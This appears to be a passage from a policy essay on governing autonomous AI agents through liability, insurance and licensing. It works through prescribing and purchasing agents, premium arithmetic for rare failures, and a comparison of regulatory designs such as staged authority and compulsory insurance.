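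A proposal for advanced AI by the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) addresses part of this problem. It would make developers strictly liable for certain harms, require them to carry insurance, and let courts award extra damages when an accident shows that a much worse one could have happened. This would extend liability to risks of harm too large for any company to pay for afterwards. But someone would still have to sue after a smaller accident, which is unlikely if patients and doctors attribute the injury to the patient's existing illness.

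The problems with relying on liability mostly disappear for ordinary contracts. Money can make up for a financial loss, and a manufacturer whose agent places a bad order bears the loss without anyone having to sue. A business that understands the risk and can survive the loss should be free to accept it. That argument is weaker for a consumer whose shopping agent signs her up for a long loan, because she may be no better than a patient at judging the software.

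### What insurance can add

Insurance helps with Shavell's second question, because an insurer can pay when a small company can't. Insurers can also check agents before deployment. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before it insured them, so it stood to lose money if its inspectors missed a crack. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a prescribing agent that lacks access to kidney tests, or charge more to cover it.

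Some insurers have started to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest one to a general liability policy won't pay for injuries or property damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a wider exclusion for professional and management liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. A hospital might then have no coverage for an agent's mistake, because its general policy excludes it and its malpractice policy covers only the work of its staff.

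Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. These policies pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, so they could cover harm from a bad update, but not if the agent has ignored kidney function from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to tests against its own standard for agents. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had this kind of insurance.

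Insurers pricing a rare failure face the same arithmetic as testers. Suppose a serious injury costs $1 million. After 3,000 clean renewals, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, so the fair premium could be anything up to $1,000 per renewal. After 30,000 clean renewals, it could be up to $100, and the insurer would need about three million clean renewals to lower that limit to $1. Records of past claims would normally narrow the range, but there are hardly any for agents that prescribe alone.

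Insurers can work with little data. They have covered satellites since 1965, when very few had flown, by charging high premiums and sharing each risk among many firms. But a satellite usually fails by itself, whereas one faulty update could cause an agent to injure patients across the country in the same week. An insurer will therefore want to limit its total payments. The Cicero Institute suggests cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, adjusted for the number of patients, plus a bond of at least $50,000. Those amounts resemble an individual doctor's policy. If an agent injured 100 patients, $3 million would provide an average of $30,000 each.

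A purchasing agent is much easier to insure. In the earlier example with a $10,000 cap and 300 clean test orders, the fair premium is at most about $100 per order, and 3,000 clean orders would reduce that maximum to about $10. The insurer can also use the caps to calculate the most it could lose if every customer's agent failed together.

### Combining approval with liability

Most proposals fall between a complete ban and unrestricted use. Four designs differ mainly in who can stop an agent before it harms anyone.

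| Design | Who can refuse beforehand | What an injured patient gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for one function | Regulator | Usual legal claims, unless the law blocks them | May delay a good agent |
| Staged authority | Regulator, at each stage | Usual legal claims | Slow injuries may appear after the agent has advanced |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Money up to the policy limit, if she wins her claim | Insurer may misjudge the risk |
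| Strict liability without approval | Nobody | A claim without proof of carelessness | Company may have no money, and patient may never sue |

The $20 kidney test, which prevents $5 million of harm once in every 20,000 renewals, shows how these designs affect a company's decisions. With compulsory insurance that covers the full amount, and premiums that reflect the company's precautions, the test saves the company $62.50 per renewal if a quarter of injured patients win compensation, so the company would pay for it. If only 1.5% win, the saving falls to $3.75 and the company skips the test. Strict liability would make cases easier to win, but it wouldn't help patients who never connect their injury with the renewal. A licence that requires the test would protect patients even if few of them sue.

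However, a licence can only require precautions the regulator knows about. If the developer discovers that its agent misunderstands patients who write in Spanish, the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to fix the problem before the next inspection. Shavell's case for using both methods is therefore convincing for medical agents.

Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a fuller version of such a system. An AI would have a licensed scope of practice, and each hospital would decide which tasks within it the AI may do there. Hospitals would monitor local results and could withdraw a task or switch the model off. The AI would take updated tests for each skill every year, and a board would review its clinical performance. These local checks are valuable because patients differ between clinics, but they don't protect people who use an agent at home,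 as Doctronic's patients do. The regulator or the insurer would have to monitor those patients' results instead.

The same licence could grant authority in stages. An agent might first draft renewals, then renew allergy tablets on its own, and later renew lisinopril for patients with a recent kidney test. Each step should depend on patients' outcomes as well as doctors' agreement, and the agent should return to full review after a serious injury or a change of model. A fixed review deadline for each step would address much of the Cicero Institute's complaint about delay.

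Purchasing agents could face much lighter requirements, with no licence for ordinary orders. The law could concentrate on vendors whose software many companies use. If one error could cost 500 customers $10,000 each, the law could require the vendor to insure against a $5 million loss. This would protect smaller customers who can't negotiate better terms, and they could still set their own spending caps.
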